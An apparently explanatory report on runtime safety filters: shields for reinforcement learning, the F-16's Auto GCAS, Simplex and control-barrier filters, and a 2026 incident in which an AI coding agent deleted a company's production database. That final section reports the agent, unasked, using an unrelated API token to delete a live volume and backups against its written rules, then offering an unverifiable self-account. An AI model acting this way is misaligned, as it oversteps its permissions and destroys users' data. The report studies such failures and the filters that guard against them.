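Removing losing states takes time proportional to the size of the game. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but realistic environments may be far larger. Engineers met the same difficulty when they applied supervisory control to factories with many machines. Designers reduce it by leaving out whatever is irrelevant to safety, such as the air temperature or the drone's destination.

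Könighofer and colleagues also describe extensions to harder settings. When only part of the state is observable, computing policies is hard or even undecidable, but one workaround is a shield that allows only some of the safe actions. When several agents act separately, most verification problems are undecidable, though researchers have built both central and distributed shields. Others have developed shields for continuous motion, which doesn't divide naturally into separate states.

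Liveness is more difficult than safety. A shield can help a drone eventually reach its destination by keeping it out of any state that makes this impossible, such as having an empty battery far away. That is enough if the learner keeps trying random actions occasionally, because the drone will then eventually get there. Without this assumption, the shield has to force the drone towards its destination at some point, and may do so too early, when the drone might soon have gone there by itself.

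Researchers first applied shielded learning to computer games and have only recently turned to robotics and self-driving cars. Könighofer and colleagues write that researchers still need to work out how to obtain a reliable model of the world, how to keep a guarantee valid as the world changes, and how to explain a shield to the people who depend on it. A shield that requires certainty that an action is safe can also block every action a delivery drone could take if other aircraft fly erratically enough, so some newer shields allow a small risk.

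## Probabilistic shields: limiting risk that cannot be removed

A classical shield can block almost every move when each one carries a small risk. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested a classical shield in a 15-cell corridor with slippery patches and a pit. Without a shield, an agent trained only for reward fell into the pit in 12.5% of runs. With the shield, it never fell, but the shield allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

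A probabilistic shield allows some risk, up to a limit set by the designer, such as a 20% chance of ever reaching a bad state. It should keep every policy within that limit while interfering as little as possible. Classical shields do both when the limit is zero, but no shield can always do both when the limit is above zero and below 100%.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

Let *V*(*s*) be the lowest probability of disaster that any policy can achieve from state *s*. The risk of an action *a* assumes that the agent takes *a* once and then behaves as safely as possible:

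*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′).

The δ-shield, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compares these two numbers. In one common form, it allows *a* if

δ × *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *V*(*s*),

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do, even where some danger is unavoidable. In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

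Computing these risks in advance for every state and action takes too long in large environments. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) compute them while the agent runs. A service robot that enters a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the other end, so the shield uses that time to assess the risk of each option there. The shield looks only a limited number of steps ahead.

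Where the lowest risk is zero, the δ-shield blocks every risky action, as a classical shield does, because any multiple of zero is zero. An additive version avoids this by allowing an action if *Q*(*s*, *a*) exceeds *V*(*s*) by no more than δ.

### Small risks that add up

Neither version limits the risk of a whole run. Suppose a robot must travel three stretches of road. On each of the first two, it can take a slow route with no risk or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. The third has only one route, which also has a 10% chance of a crash. The limit for the whole trip is a 20% chance of a crash. The probabilities come from an example by Heck and colleagues.

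| First stretch | Second stretch | Risk of a crash | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0.100 | Yes |
| Shortcut | Slow | 0.190 | Yes |
| Slow | Shortcut | 0.190 | Yes |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 0.271 | No |

At the start of each stretch, the lowest attainable risk is 0.1 and the shortcut's risk is 0.19, so the δ-shield makes the same decision both times. If δ is below about 0.53, it allows both shortcuts and the risk can reach 0.271. If δ is higher, it blocks both, even for a robot that would have taken only one. To allow a shortcut on either stretch but not both, the shield needs a record of what the robot has already done.

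A fixed threshold has the same weakness. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes shields that allow an action if its risk is at or below a threshold, and allow only the least risky action if every action exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.2, such a shield would allow both shortcuts, because each has a risk of 0.19 when the robot reaches it.

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in an extension of MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. In one environment, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, averaging five runs of each. Agents with either shield earned high reward early in training, with "only a small number of safety violations". The unshielded agent eventually earned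 a reasonable reward too, but fell into the lava throughout training.

Some falls are expected at these thresholds. Even if the risk of falling during a whole episode stayed at 1%, a thousand episodes would include about ten falls. The researchers show the violations only in a plot, so it is hard to tell how much the stricter threshold helped. In a second environment, where a patrolling opponent tried to catch the agent, they could set the threshold to zero. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal quickly and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent was still getting caught at the end of training.

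One way to limit the total risk is to divide the limit among the steps. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) give each step its own threshold, and the thresholds add up to no more than the overall limit. If an action's risk exceeds the threshold for its step, a backup policy trained for safety takes over. They prove that the total stays within the limit under stated conditions, one of which is that the backup policy is safe enough at the start. On the three roads, however, an equal division would give each stretch a threshold of 0.067. Both shortcuts would exceed this threshold, even though the overall limit allows one of them.

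### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. In their example, an agent's first step leads to state *s*₁ or *s*₂ with equal probability. In either state, the agent chooses between a safe action and a fatal one, and the run then ends. The limit on the total risk is 0.5.

| Choice in *s*₁ | Choice in *s*₂ | Total risk | Acceptable |
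|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

Suppose a shield keeps every policy within the limit and never changes an acceptable one. When a run of the policy in the last row, which always chooses the fatal action, reaches *s*₁, the shield must either block that action or allow it.

If the shield blocks the action, it must also block it for the policy in the second row, because that policy has behaved identically so far and the shield has no information about what it would have done in *s*₂. The second policy is acceptable, so the shield would be interfering with it unnecessarily.

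If the shield allows the fatal action in *s*₁, it must block the one in *s*₂, because otherwise the last policy fails every time. A run that reaches *s*₂ looks the same under the last policy as under the third, so the shield also blocks the third policy, even though that policy is acceptable. Both possibilities contradict the assumption, so no such shield exists. Adding a random step at the beginning extends the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

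More computing power would not help, because the missing information is what the agent would have done in a state it never reached. The problem does not arise in a constrained Markov decision process, where the designer chooses a single policy and can add up its risk over both states. It also does not arise when the risk limit is zero, because a fatal choice in one state is then unacceptable whatever the agent would do in the other.

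### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore has to assume something about the paths the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, with each step weighted by the probability of getting that far, and allows a choice if

Σ P(path up to step *k*) × [*Q*(*s*ₖ, choice) − *V*(*s*ₖ)] ≤ limit − *V*(*s*₀).

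On the three roads, the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield allows it. The robot reaches the second stretch with probability 0.9, so a second shortcut would add 0.081. The total would be 0.171, which is more than 0.1, so the shield blocks the second shortcut. If the robot takes the slow road first, the shield allows the second shortcut.

The same calculation fails when the first step can lead to two different states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each with probability 0.5. A fatal choice in either state adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the limit. No single run includes both choices, so the shield allows both, and the worst policy, which makes the fatal choice in each state, fails every time.

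The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible on the other paths, so it allows risky choices only after the agent has been cautious enough to compensate. The worst policy on the three roads has a risk of 0.271, so the robot must reduce the risk by at least 0.071 to meet the limit. Taking the slow road on the first stretch reduces it by 0.081. The shield therefore blocks the first shortcut but allows the second. In the two-state example, it blocks both fatal actions because either would be too risky if the agent were also reckless in the other state.

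### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield blocks more than it needs to. In the two-state example, a shield could allow the fatal action in *s*₁ and block it in *s*₂, and the risk would never exceed 0.5. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe.

There are usually many saturated shields. For any *p* between 0 and 1, one of them lets the agent take the fatal action with probability at most *p* in *s*₁ and at most 1 − *p* in *s*₂. The total risk is then at most 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5. This bound is the same for every *p*, so choosing how to divide the allowed risk between the two states requires some other criterion.

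| Shield | Keeps every policy within the limit | When it leaves a policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| δ-shield | No | No general guarantee |
| Optimistic | No | Whenever the policy is acceptable |
| Pessimistic | Yes | If no unacceptable policy could have made the same choices so far |
| Saturated | Yes | For a set of policies that no safe shield can extend |

The optimistic shield has a weaker safety guarantee. It ensures only that the choices it has allowed on the current path always fit at least one acceptable policy. In their conclusion, Heck and colleagues list it among the shields that guarantee safety, but their theorem proves only this weaker property.

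They prove that a saturated shield always exists but have no general algorithm for computing one, so they approach one step by step. They begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of an agent's past choices. For each choice, they calculate the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield allowed it, and add the choice only if that risk is within the limit. The resulting shield depends on the order of the log. If a fatal choice in *s*₁ comes first, it uses up the whole risk allowance, and the shield will never permit one in *s*₂.

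The method also works without an existing log. An online version blocks a new choice the first time it occurs, checks it after the episode and may permit it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. The shield would permit the fatal action in *s*₁ during a run that reached *s*₁, and the fatal action in *s*₂ during a run that reached *s*₂. Each update would be safe on its own, but an agent that always chose the fatal action would fail every time.

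### How much the shields allow

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on the corridor, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem in which a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The largest model had about 87,000 states. The table gives results for an agent that ignores safety, with a risk limit of 20%. From the third column on, each cell gives the risk with the shield, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

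| Environment | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built online | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2.0% | 12.5%; 73.5% | 12.5%; 93.6% | 12.5%; 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; about 100% | 6.2%; 87.0% | 9.7%; 90.8% |
| Smaller drone grid | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; about 100% | 16.0%; 53.8% | 20.0%; 65.6% |
| Larger drone grid | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 19.7%; 73.3% | 20.0%; 74.3% |

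The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in two of the four environments. In power management, it allowed nearly every choice even when the limit was 1%, whereas the shield built from logs kept the risk at 1.0% and allowed 79.2% of choices. On the larger drone grid, the δ-shield stayed within the 20% limit and allowed more choices than the new shields, but its design did not guarantee this.

Every environment had at least one risk-free policy, so the original δ-shield behaved like the classical one for any δ. The pessimistic shield was also too conservative to be useful, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

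The constructed shields need a lot of data because they evaluate each choice along with all the earlier ones. On the smaller drone grid, an agent that moved at random hardly benefited. Even with a limit of 20%, the shield built from logs allowed 72.2% of its choices, the same as the classical shield. A simpler version that uses only the current state allowed 81.2% at a risk of 2.7%, but it often allowed other agents far fewer choices, including only 23.9% for the reward-seeking agent on the same grid.

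Most of the log-based shields had nearly reached their final performance after 40,000 construction steps. Even the slowest combination of shield and environment handled about 700 decisions per second, so speed was not the main obstacle in these tests.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these calculations assume that the designer knows the probability of every outcome. Unlike a classical shield, a probabilistic one can fail because a probability is wrong, for example if the designer enters a crash probability of 0.05 for a road where the true value is 0.1.

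*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each exact probability with a range estimated from earlier runs or a simulator. The shield keeps the risk within the limit even for the worst probabilities in those ranges. The real system therefore stays within the limit if the ranges contain the true values, which holds with a confidence the designer chooses. The paper also reports that shields based on single best estimates can violate the limit.

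They prove that every policy their shield admits is safe for all probabilities in the ranges, and that under mild assumptions the shield admits every such policy. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' theorem because here the agent gives the shield extra information. Along with each action, the agent declares how much of its risk allowance it reserves for each state that might follow. The worst-case average of these amounts must not exceed the current allowance.

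In the two-state example, an agent that plans to be reckless only in *s*₁ would reserve 1 for *s*₁ and 0 for *s*₂. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts the declaration and later enforces it. An agent that plans to be reckless in both states would have to reserve 1 for each, and the shield would reject that declaration. The declaration gives the shield information about the other state, which Heck and colleagues' shields lack.

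Uncertainty makes the shield stricter. If the probability of reaching *s*₁ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, reserving 1 for *s*₁ and 0 for *s*₂ gives a worst-case average of 0.6. The shield blocks this assignment even if the true probability is 0.5. More data narrows the range, and in the experiments the agents' rewards improved with more samples.

### Learning the probabilities along the way

Without earlier data, the agent has to collect its own, which may be dangerous. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Their system estimates the probabilities during training and, by default, recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with an estimated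 probability of at least 95%. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

This gives no guarantee for the training period. The shield does not account for risk already taken, and the agent bypasses it in the 5% of steps where it explores at random. Brorholt and colleagues allowed this bypass deliberately, because a cautious shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one that the agent has hardly tried. When they confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent tended to stop trying new actions once it had one permitted route, and in two of five environments it missed better routes.

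The shield still made a large difference in some tests. In one environment, the agent earned rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The policy trained without a shield was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% with the adaptive shield and 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities. But the agent with the adaptive shield earned an average reward of 8.27, compared with 19.86 for the agent whose shield used the true probabilities and 30.35 for the unshielded agent.

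Assuming the worst about unknown probabilities didn't always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. The estimates for that route became precise, so it looked safer than alternatives the agent had rarely tried. The shield therefore kept the agent on the imperfect route.

The shield's lookahead also has to be long enough. In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then had to stay on the chosen road for 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield allowed the dangerous road, and the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road, and 0.0% of episodes were unsafe. At the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also cut the average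 reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

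## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a safety filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16 fighters. Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then pulls it up and hands control back. A shield works out in advance which actions are safe in each of a finite number of states. Because an aircraft's position, speed and attitude vary continuously, Auto GCAS instead simulates its escape manoeuvre repeatedly during the flight.

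The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system together. It addresses accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. They may happen when a pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn, becomes disoriented or concentrates too long on a target.

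*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times over the radio to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

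### One fixed manoeuvre

The F-16 version has a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll until the wings are level followed by a pull-up at 5 g. During the flight, the system repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from its sensors.
2. Predict the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now.
3. Compare that path with a stored terrain map, adding a safety buffer to the height of the ground.
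4. If the path touches the buffer, start the recovery.
5. Return control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the terrain.

Step 3 depends on the path of the recovery, not the pilot's present course. A pilot can therefore dive straight at a hill without triggering the system, as long as a pull-up would still clear the hill.

The designers chose a fixed manoeuvre over having the system compute the best escape for each situation because they could verify a fixed manoeuvre beforehand, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their training. Systems for less agile aircraft may compare three or more manoeuvres, and a related system for avoiding other aircraft compares nine.

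### Preventing collisions came third

Hobbs and colleagues list the main requirements for Auto GCAS in order of precedence.

| Rank | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | The pilot can interrupt a recovery. The system does not start one during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or after a supporting subsystem has failed. |
| 2 | Do not interfere | The system does not start a recovery during landing. The pilot can choose the level of protection or turn the system off. |
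| 3 | Prevent collisions | The system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when the predicted recovery path meets the buffered terrain. |

An F-16 pilot can overrule Auto GCAS, whereas in Weld and Etzioni's softbot the safety constraint took precedence over what the user wanted. Hobbs and colleagues say that letting the pilot overrule the system was critical to getting it accepted. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably make pilots switch the system off.

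Engineers call an unnecessary intervention a nuisance activation. The designers of Auto GCAS defined it using the "time available", which is how much longer the system could wait before its recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, they rated the timing and their anxiety. From these results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

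The system therefore has to act within a window of 1.5 seconds. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was losing at least 900 feet per second, or about 1,350 feet in that window. Larger buffers allow for bigger errors in the map or the prediction, but they make the system intervene earlier. Pilots can choose the "norm" mode, which has adequate buffers for most flying, or the "min" mode, which shrinks them for low-level flight but gives less protection.

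Other machines need a different balance. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays its passengers by a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the door on someone.

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines a last-second recovery by two conditions. The recovery must use the strongest command the aircraft allows, and the lowest point of its path must touch the edge of the keep-out zone above the ground without entering it. A recovery that used a weaker command or stayed above the zone would have started earlier than necessary.

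### Twelve years in service

Before installing the system, the Air Force flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. Even if every fly-up had been independent and typical of real emergencies, this record would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 560, with 95% confidence. Installation began in September 2014, and by 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one early case the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

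The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division said the system had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get it (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

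Counting saves takes some judgement. The Air Force Safety Center counts three for the F-22, which has a different version of the system, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In two F-16 incidents over Nevada, the pilots were unconscious when the system started its recovery, at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both woke during the pull-up and helped complete it, Popular Science reports, and the Safety Center credits the system with saving both lives.

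A count of saves does not measure how often the system fails to act, or acts when it shouldn't. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground.

Auto GCAS can also fail when other aircraft systems fail. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea. Taiwan had ordered Auto GCAS but not yet installed it, partly because its older aircraft have analogue flight controls and Lockheed Martin had to adapt the system to them. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warns against blaming the crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS depends on data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

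The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026).

### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of a general design called the Simplex architecture. A main controller normally operates the system. It can be a person, a neural network or a complicated program, and it doesn't need to be verified. A monitor switches control to a simple backup controller before it is too late for the backup to succeed.

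Like a shield, the monitor must act before a violation becomes unavoidable. It keeps the system in a safe set, which contains only states from which the system can satisfy the rule forever.

In the version that relies on simulation, the monitor checks each command from the main controller as follows:

1. Predict the state that the command would lead to one step later.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state.
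3. Pass the command on if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height.
4. Otherwise, use the backup controller's command.

The proof uses the same induction as for a shield and also holds whatever the main controller does, so engineers can replace or retrain that controller without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with the filter in place.

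Even the backup does not need to be reliable if the monitor checks each path it proposes. When the backup fails to find a new safe path, the system can follow the last one that passed the check, so a neural network can serve as the backup too.

Combining several such filters is harder. Suppose an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If each danger has its own monitor and the switch gives ground avoidance priority, the pull-up may carry the aircraft across the airspace boundary. An integrated filter could choose a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more to build.

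Switching can also make a system jerk back and forth between two controllers. Auto GCAS prevents this by continuing its recovery until the aircraft is on a clear path. Another solution is to correct the main controller's command gradually.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how far a system is from danger. Call this margin *h*. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The filter allows a command only if

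d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size. It then stays at or above *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which never reaches zero if *h* was positive at the start. For *h* to qualify as a control barrier function, some available command must satisfy the condition in every safe state.

The filter usually picks the allowed command closest to the one the main controller requested:

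minimise ‖*u* − *u*_desired‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

Suppose a robot is approaching a wall and must stay at least 2 metres away. The command sets its speed *v* towards the wall. If *D* is its distance from the wall, then *h* = *D* − 2 and d*h*/d*t* = −*v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α(*D* − 2). With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when 6 metres away and up to 0.5 m/s when 3 metres away.

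If the main controller always requests 1.5 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 5 metres from the wall. The filter then slows the robot smoothly, so that it keeps approaching the 2-metre line without reaching it. With α = 1, the filter would not intervene until the robot was 3.5 metres from the wall. A larger α therefore means fewer nuisance interventions but harder braking.

If something pushes the robot to 1.5 metres, *h* is −0.5 and the same condition requires it to back away at 0.25 m/s or more.

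### The largest safe set

This calculation assumed that the robot can change its speed instantly. A car that can slow by only 1 m/s each second when braking needs *v*²/2 metres to stop. The last column of the table gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop 2 metres from the wall, √(2(*D* − 2)).

| Distance from wall | Margin *h* | Speed the simple rule allows | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
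|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 18 m | 9.0 m/s | 6.0 m/s |
| 10 m | 8 m | 4.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 6 m | 4 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.4 m/s |

At 20 metres from the wall, the simple rule lets the car drive at 9 m/s, although it would need 40.5 metres to stop. At 3 metres, the rule is stricter than it needs to be. To ensure the car can stop in time, the designer has to include speed in the margin, for instance with *h* = *D* − 2 − *v*²/2 while the car is approaching the wall. Aircraft have a similar problem because a pitch command changes their height only after a delay.

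The last column marks the edge of the largest possible safe set, which consists of all states from which some sequence of commands avoids the wall. Reachability analysis is the general way to compute this set. It starts from the forbidden states and works backwards in time to find every state from which the system cannot avoid them, much as the shield algorithm removed losing states from the water-tank game. For continuous motion, this means solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, typically on a grid covering all possible states.

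The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points for each variable, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 points. A simplified F-16 model with eight variables would need 10¹⁶. Simulating a backup manoeuvre during flight avoids this calculation, because the computer follows only one path at a time. But the resulting safe set contains only the states from which that manoeuvre works, so the filter may intervene when a different escape is still possible.

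### What the guarantee assumes

All these filters support the same kind of claim, that the system never leaves its safe set whatever the main controller commands. For an aircraft, the claim depends on these conditions:

- the aircraft is in the safe set when the filter starts;
- the model correctly predicts how the aircraft responds to commands;
- the map includes the terrain ahead;
- the sensors report the position, speed and attitude accurately enough;
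- wind and other disturbances stay within the limits the designer allowed for;
- the filter is on, and its commands reach the control surfaces in time.

Designers can allow for uncertainty by having the system simulate a range of possible paths and intervene if any of them breaks a rule. A wider range protects against stronger winds and larger sensor errors, but it causes earlier interventions. Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, so a long backup manoeuvre needs a wider range of paths than a short one.

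If the navigation system reported the aircraft's attitude wrongly, an Auto GCAS recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the components it relies on and does not start a recovery if one has failed. The "do no harm" requirement takes precedence here over preventing a collision, so the pilot has no protection until the fault clears.

### Guardrails for human and AI pilots

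Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for trying out new flight software. Their system, Guardrails, simulates a 180-degree turn at constant altitude as its backup manoeuvre. The margin *h* is the smallest one the aircraft would have during that turn, and it also takes into account whether the turn ends safely. Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

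*u* = (1 − λ) *u*_pilot + λ *u*_backup, where λ = e^(−β max(0, *h*)).

If β is 0.7, for example, the backup contributes about 3% of the command at a margin of 5, 50% at a margin of 1 and all of it at zero. This blend avoids the derivatives of *h* that ordinary control barrier filters need, which take a lot of computation for an aircraft.

In September 2024, a human pilot tested Guardrails in 14 scenarios over five flights and tried to break its limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a boundary around the permitted airspace. Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails completed every test. As far as they know, it was the first filter based on control barrier functions to be flown on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

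The force on the pilot nevertheless exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept the commanded force within the limit, but its model of how the aircraft responds was too simple. Singletary and colleagues could have prevented this with an extra margin or a better model. The model also treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind.

Guardrails began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. A stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and they suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to help prevent this.

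Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails to supervise AI pilots too, and AI can fly the X-62, but a human flew it in all these tests. The proof covers both kinds of pilot because it places almost no conditions on the pilot's commands. Still, a learned pilot could test the model's accuracy more severely than a person does in five flights. If its reward favours hard turns, it may learn to keep requesting more than 4 g, and the small overshoot could then occur in every turn.

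## The PocketOS database deletion, 2026: limits stated only as instructions

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent had been given written rules against guessing and certain destructive commands, but there was no separate component, like Auto GCAS in the F-16, to block the delete command.

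### Nine seconds

The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from a cloud provider called Railway. The main source for the events is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* supplies the date. Crane describes these steps:

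1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is for testing and is meant to be separate from production, the live system.
2. It ran into a problem with login details and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
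4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume.
5. Railway deleted the production database and its backups without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars they had booked, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

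### Two accounts of the same deletion

Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine to delete a production volume. Its account of the token and the backups differs from the one in Crane's post.

| Question | Crane, the day after | Railway, some days later |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had fewer powers? | No, every token has full powers | Yes, a token can cover a single project or environment, but this one covered the whole account |
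| What happened to the backups? | They were on the same volume and went with it | They looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disasters |
| Is the data back? | Railway had no answer after 30 hours | Yes, all of it |

Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as apparently complete and adds that neither Cursor nor Anthropic seemed to have commented. Most of what is known about the agent's steps before the deletion therefore comes from Crane.

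Some press reports contain errors or were soon out of date. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reported that about three months of data were permanently lost, and Techzine wrote that recent months could not be fully recovered. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) mentions the recovery but claims that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources", whereas Crane and Abdelwahab both describe the deletion as the agent's own initiative.

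Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

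### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this a confession and treats it as the agent's own record of the rules it broke.

The agent's answer is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model answers questions about its earlier actions as it answers any others, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. An apology listing broken rules fits a conversation about a deleted database, whether or not it describes the computation that produced the command. Parts of the answer can be checked. The command exists, and Crane says the quoted rules match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. But nothing outside the answer supports the statement that the agent had guessed.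 The answer shows that the model could connect the rules with the deletion when asked, but not that it did so beforehand.

### A rule about git

The rule the agent quoted begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and makes an exception for explicit requests. Git is a program that records the history of source code. The rule's two examples, a forced push and a hard reset, can destroy parts of that history or unsaved work. The agent deleted the volume with curl, a program for sending web requests, so it did not break the rule as written.

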